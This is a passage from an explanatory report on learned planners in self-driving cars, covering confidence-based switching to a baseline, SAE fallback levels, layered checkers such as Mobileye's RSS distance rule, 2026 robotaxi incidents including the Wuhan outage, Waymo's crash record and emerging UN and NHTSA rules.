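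The confidence estimate is harder to get right, because a rare crash may be missing from the data. Suppose the baseline waits for a large gap when it joins a motorway, while the learned policy accepts smaller ones. Each successful merge earns the learned policy one point more than waiting, but it crashes once in 500 merges and loses 1,000 points, so on average it does about one point worse per merge than the baseline. Yet there is an 82% chance that its first 100 merges include no crash. The data would then show a one-point gain on every merge, and a confidence estimate based on the spread of those results would strongly favour the more dangerous policy.

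Hoeffding's inequality gives a stricter estimate, which allows for crashes that have not yet happened by using the full range of possible scores, here 1,001 points. But reducing its margin of error to one point would take about 1.5 million merges, and the baseline would remain in control until then. Designers can reduce this number by combining data from different merges, but only if the merges really are similar, and a wet junction may look almost the same to the system as a dry one.

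The system also needs evidence about actions that the baseline never takes. This can come from a simulator, with the weaknesses already described, or from trying those actions on the road, which exposes people to the risk being measured. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving Based on Data-Driven Risk Quantification* (2024) discusses a related method by Cao but still describes safety during learning as difficult to ensure.

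Finally, the baseline must be able to take over from wherever the learned policy has put the car. If the learned policy starts to overtake on a country road and its confidence drops when an oncoming car appears, a baseline that never overtakes may have no suitable plan. Comparing the two policies' average performance beforehand would not reveal this, so the system would also have to check, before pulling out, that the baseline could return the car to its lane from any point in the manoeuvre.

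## What does a self-driving car do when its planner fails?

If nobody in the car is ready to take over, the car must stop itself safely. Developers add checkers, backups and remote helpers to the learned planner, but these work only if a person or system detects that the plan is bad. Reports from 2026 describe robotaxis that blocked traffic or injured their test drivers when they stopped, and others that kept driving into floods, smoke and roadworks.

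### Who takes over at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE is an engineering association, and the same document defines the levels of driving automation. Four of its terms matter here:

- **Dynamic driving task.** This is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and responding to other road users.
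- **Operational design domain.** These are the conditions the system is designed for, such as certain streets in dry weather.
- **Fallback.** After a relevant failure, or when the car leaves its design domain, a person or the system must either take over the driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition. IT Law Wiki's *DDT fallback* gives the full wording.
- **Minimal risk condition.** This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The reasons listed in Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) include a mechanical breakdown and a human driver who does not respond to a request.

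| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A person, with help from the system | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The system, in set conditions | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | The system, in set conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

At level 3, the person must respond to a request from the system or an obvious vehicle failure, then decide whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. Some level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a free hard shoulder. They are still level 3, according to the J3016 notes that Connected Automated Driving reproduces, because they cannot guarantee a stop in every situation that needs one. If the person needs ten seconds to look up, understand the situation and take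 the wheel, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres before they are in control.

Driverless robotaxis have to work at level 4, where the system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition after a malfunction, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation explains. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous. A car standing in the middle lane of a motorway is stable and stopped, but whether that reduces the risk of a crash depends on the traffic behind it and on what else the car could have done.

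### Layers around a learned planner

A planner can fail in two ways. Its computer may crash or stop sending commands, which a simple timer can detect, or everything may work as designed while the planner outputs a dangerous path. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call protection against the first kind of failure *functional* safety and protection against the second *nominal* safety. They point out that a functionally safe car can still crash because of bad driving logic.

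A layered design covers both. Suppose a robotaxi's planner proposes moving into a gap in the next lane while a motorcycle is approaching in that lane.

1. The learned planner outputs the lane change as a path for the next few seconds.
2. An independent checker compares the path with the positions and speeds of nearby road users and rejects it.
3. A backup planner, simpler than the first, proposes staying in the lane and slowing down. This is the Simplex design applied to driving.
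4. If the backup has no acceptable path either, or if the main computer has failed, the car carries out a controlled stop, on the shoulder if it can reach one.
5. Once the car is stationary, a remote worker looks at its camera images and helps it continue or sends someone to collect it.

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the US, trains its driving model partly by RL in a simulator and uses a separate onboard validation layer to verify the paths the model generates, according to its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The post does not explain what the layer checks or what the car does when the layer rejects a path.

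Waymo's description also leaves open how independent the validation layer is from the model that proposes the paths. Waymo writes that the large model behind its driving system produces both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation", and that the version in the car mirrors that model's structure. If the validation layer relies on those signals, it could miss a pedestrian that the model missed.

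NVIDIA instead runs two complete systems side by side. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end AI system paired with a "classical safety stack", which duplicates sensing, planning and execution. RL training nearly halved close encounters for the Alpamayo family of models in NVIDIA's tests. These models run on the AI side, according to NVIDIA's product page, so a car built this way would not depend on them alone.

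Kani does not explain which system the car follows when the two disagree. The article highlights a top European safety rating for a Mercedes-Benz that uses the software, but that rating covers crash protection and driver assistance, so it is not evidence that the car could operate safely without a driver.

Two systems help most when they fail for different reasons. If each misses one hazard in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one hazard in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain that blinds both systems, both miss about one hazard in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

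### Mobileye's rule for following distance

Mobileye, which makes driving systems for carmakers, has published the most explicit checker, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five rules of careful driving into formulas. Mobileye lists the rules in slides published by NIST, the US standards institute: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not assume right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. An AI planner proposes an action, and RSS checks whether it is safe. If the car is already in danger, RSS triggers a preset response for the rule that applies.

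The first rule requires a minimum gap to the vehicle in front. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

d_min = max( 0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2b_f) )

Here v is the car's own speed, v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at b, the least braking it can rely on, while the vehicle in front brakes at b_f, the hardest it could manage.

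For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, take ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The required gap is

10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m

The minimum gap is about half of the 40 metres in the two-second rule. Mobileye explains that when the gap falls below this minimum, the car brakes until it has restored the gap or stopped.

The 22 metres are enough only if the assumptions hold. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it slows far more sharply than the assumed 8 m/s². The following car travels 10 metres before it reacts, which leaves 12 metres for braking, and it hits the wreck at about 58 km/h. On a wet road where the following car can brake at only 3 m/s² and the car in front at 4 m/s², the formula would require 34 metres, so a checker set for dry roads would fail just as the earlier shield did. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted companies to settle these values with regulators.

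*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. As with any shield, the proof covers the model but not the sensors that supply its inputs.

RSS aims to ensure that the car never *causes* a crash, much like the "legal safety" usually proved for traffic shields. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer such a rule over test drives because demonstrating their target of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. As in other Simplex designs, developers can retrain the planner without changing the checker.

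### Why stopping can be dangerous

On the night of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune.

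Nobody was injured, and police said passengers were able to leave the cars safely, according to the Reuters report in GDN Online. The traffic officer added that some had hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. The cars were stopped and probably stable, but they blocked the road and left some passengers waiting inside.

The outage also exposed the risk that a shared fault can stop a whole fleet at once, which does not appear when engineers assess one car at a time. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalled independently for one hour in every 1,000, about one would be stalled at any moment, and there would almost never be 100 stalled at once. China and the US had about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News, and the agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035.

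Remote assistance is weakest when many cars stop at once. Suppose one remote worker covers 20 cars and each stuck car takes five minutes to sort out. If all 20 stop together, the last passenger waits 100 minutes. If a lost connection caused the stop, the worker may not be able to reach the car. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one of the cars gave the cause as a "network issue", and that a professor at Tongji University suspected a breakdown in communication. The police said only that it was a "system failure".

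A sudden stop can hurt people even when the car hits nothing. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash, according to a TechCrunch investigation of workplace-safety data, summarised in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. The most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that was not there. Zoox contractors said the driving software sometimes shut down and stopped the car. TechCrunch noted that the data are incomplete.

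Hard braking also endangers the cars behind. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag, with a human driver 20 metres behind at the same speed. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The cars collide 2.4 seconds after the robotaxi starts braking, with the rear one travelling about 46 km/h faster. If the robotaxi had slowed at 3 m/s², the same driver would have stayed at least 14 metres away. Under RSS the human is to blame in the first case for following too closely, but the robotaxi's passengers are still in a crash. A good fallback therefore brakes hard only for a danger that is close and reasonably certain.

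Even a gentle stop can leave a car in the way of emergency crews. Streetsblog USA reports that in July 2026, NHTSA warned developers about a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, complained that emergency crews do not bring extra people to move a stalled car, according to Stillman's Bloomberg report, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. An ambulance crew needs the car to keep moving or to let somebody else move it, and a fallback that ends with the parking brake on prevents both.

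### When the car fails to stop

Most of the 2026 recalls concern the opposite mistake, driving into a hazard. Zoox recalled more than 100 vehicles in July for failing to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency scene. A few months earlier, Waymo issued a recall after several taxis drove into flooded streets, according to Engadget. Stillman reports that Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service because cars had driven through construction zones at speed.

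In these cases, a backup planner or a carefully designed stop could have helped only if something had triggered it. The car kept driving as usual after leaving the conditions it could handle. The gridworld agents failed in the same way when the crossing moved and they ran into the lava, although a robotaxi has far more ways to detect a change.

Making the trigger more sensitive would detect more floods but also cause more needless stops. Suppose a car passes 100 objects per kilometre and mistakes one harmless object in a million for a hazard. It would brake needlessly about once every 10,000 km, and a fleet covering a million kilometres a day would do so 100 times a day. Developers can reduce both kinds of error only by improving perception, or by responding to doubt with something milder than a full stop, such as slowing down or taking another route.

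The public reports do not attribute any of these incidents to a component trained by RL. A missed flood could result from errors in perception, maps, planning or the definition of the car's operating conditions, and the Wuhan outage may have been unrelated to path planning. The incidents are evidence about how fallback works in deployed vehicles, whatever kind of planner they use.

### Waymo's crash record

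Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Streetsblog USA. Engadget puts the figure at roughly 65%. Waymo's own comparison covers more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. In the conference presentation *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) reported reductions of 82% to 92% in crashes with any injury, crashes with a serious injury or worse, and crashes in which an airbag inflated.

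The institute's figure deserves more weight because the company did not produce it. Both figures are much stronger evidence than simulator results because they come from real streets. But they measure a complete service, including its validation layer, remote staff and chosen operating areas, so they do not show how the learned planner would perform alone. They also do not apply to other companies. Engadget reported that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

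Deaths are still too rare to show whether the cars are safer than average. At the average US rate, 170 million miles of driving would include about two deaths, so a car no safer than average would have a 13% chance of covering that distance without any. Streetsblog USA points out that crash counts also leave out blocked ambulances and passengers stranded on an overpass. A car that stopped whenever it was unsure could have an excellent crash record and still seriously disrupt other road users.

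### What the rules ask for

Regulators have begun to require evidence about fallback, though none of the main rules specifies in numbers how safe a stop must be.

| Rule or standard | Status | What it asks about fallback |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart | Adopted in June 2026 | A documented safety argument, and a stop when the system cannot continue |
| NHTSA performance standards | In development | Nothing specific yet |
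| ISO 23793-1 | Published in 2024, voluntary | Minimum performance for stopping in lane or on the shoulder |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022, voluntary | Analysis and tests of dangers that arise without any fault |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020, voluntary | A safety case that covers faults and degraded operation |

The UN rules are the first global ones for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, monitor cars after sale and fit a data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but CTV News reported that the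 secretary of the responsible working party had told AFP they would take effect in January 2027. The second date is more specific and comes from an official who handles the process.

The same requirements exist in two legal forms. Under a 1958 agreement, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, China and Canada belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide what to adopt. US law does not change automatically, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. China's representative said in January that the country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detail, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

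The approach relies more on a *safety case*, like the one researchers began to assemble for the AI Clinician, and on monitoring the car in use than on tests with a pass mark. Sidley's account of the draft includes duties such as not causing a collision and reducing the severity of one the car cannot avoid, but gives no numerical limits for them. This suits a technology that regulators cannot yet assess with a few standard tests, but it makes the quality of the evidence depend on how hard the approval authority questions it.

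The rules state when the car must reach what UN documents call a "mitigated risk condition", but not how or where it should stop. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. Its examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space. A robotaxi stopped in its lane on a Wuhan overpass could match the first example.

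In April 2026, SAE raised a related gap in the draft. Manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach the stopped state, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). SAE also proposed guidance that every automated system should try to reach a safe location when it leaves its operating conditions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN forum amended the fallback requirements before the vote, and officials were still reviewing the guidance in September. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, described the rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

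The US has no federal performance standard for automated driving. According to NHTSA, a manufacturer may put automated cars on the road if they meet existing vehicle standards and state law. Those standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. The agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests, and Morrison hopes to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029, according to Stillman. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to support this work, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.

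NHTSA is also removing obstacles to deploying driverless vehicles. It allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, subject to oversight, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*. In June it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. On the same day it proposed letting cars without manual controls omit the brake pedal, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*. The proposal would require on-board systems to control the brakes, so a car that complied could still brake if it lost its connection.

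The voluntary standards cover other parts of the problem. ISO 21448 deals with nominal safety, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera, and calls for developers to look for such conditions and test them. UL 4600 calls for a complete safety case for an autonomous product. According to a summary of the ISO (2024) standard, ISO 23793-1 covers the whole stopping manoeuvre but not the methods for detecting when one is needed. A car could therefore meet the requirements for a controlled stop and still drive into a flooded street because nothing triggered the stop.
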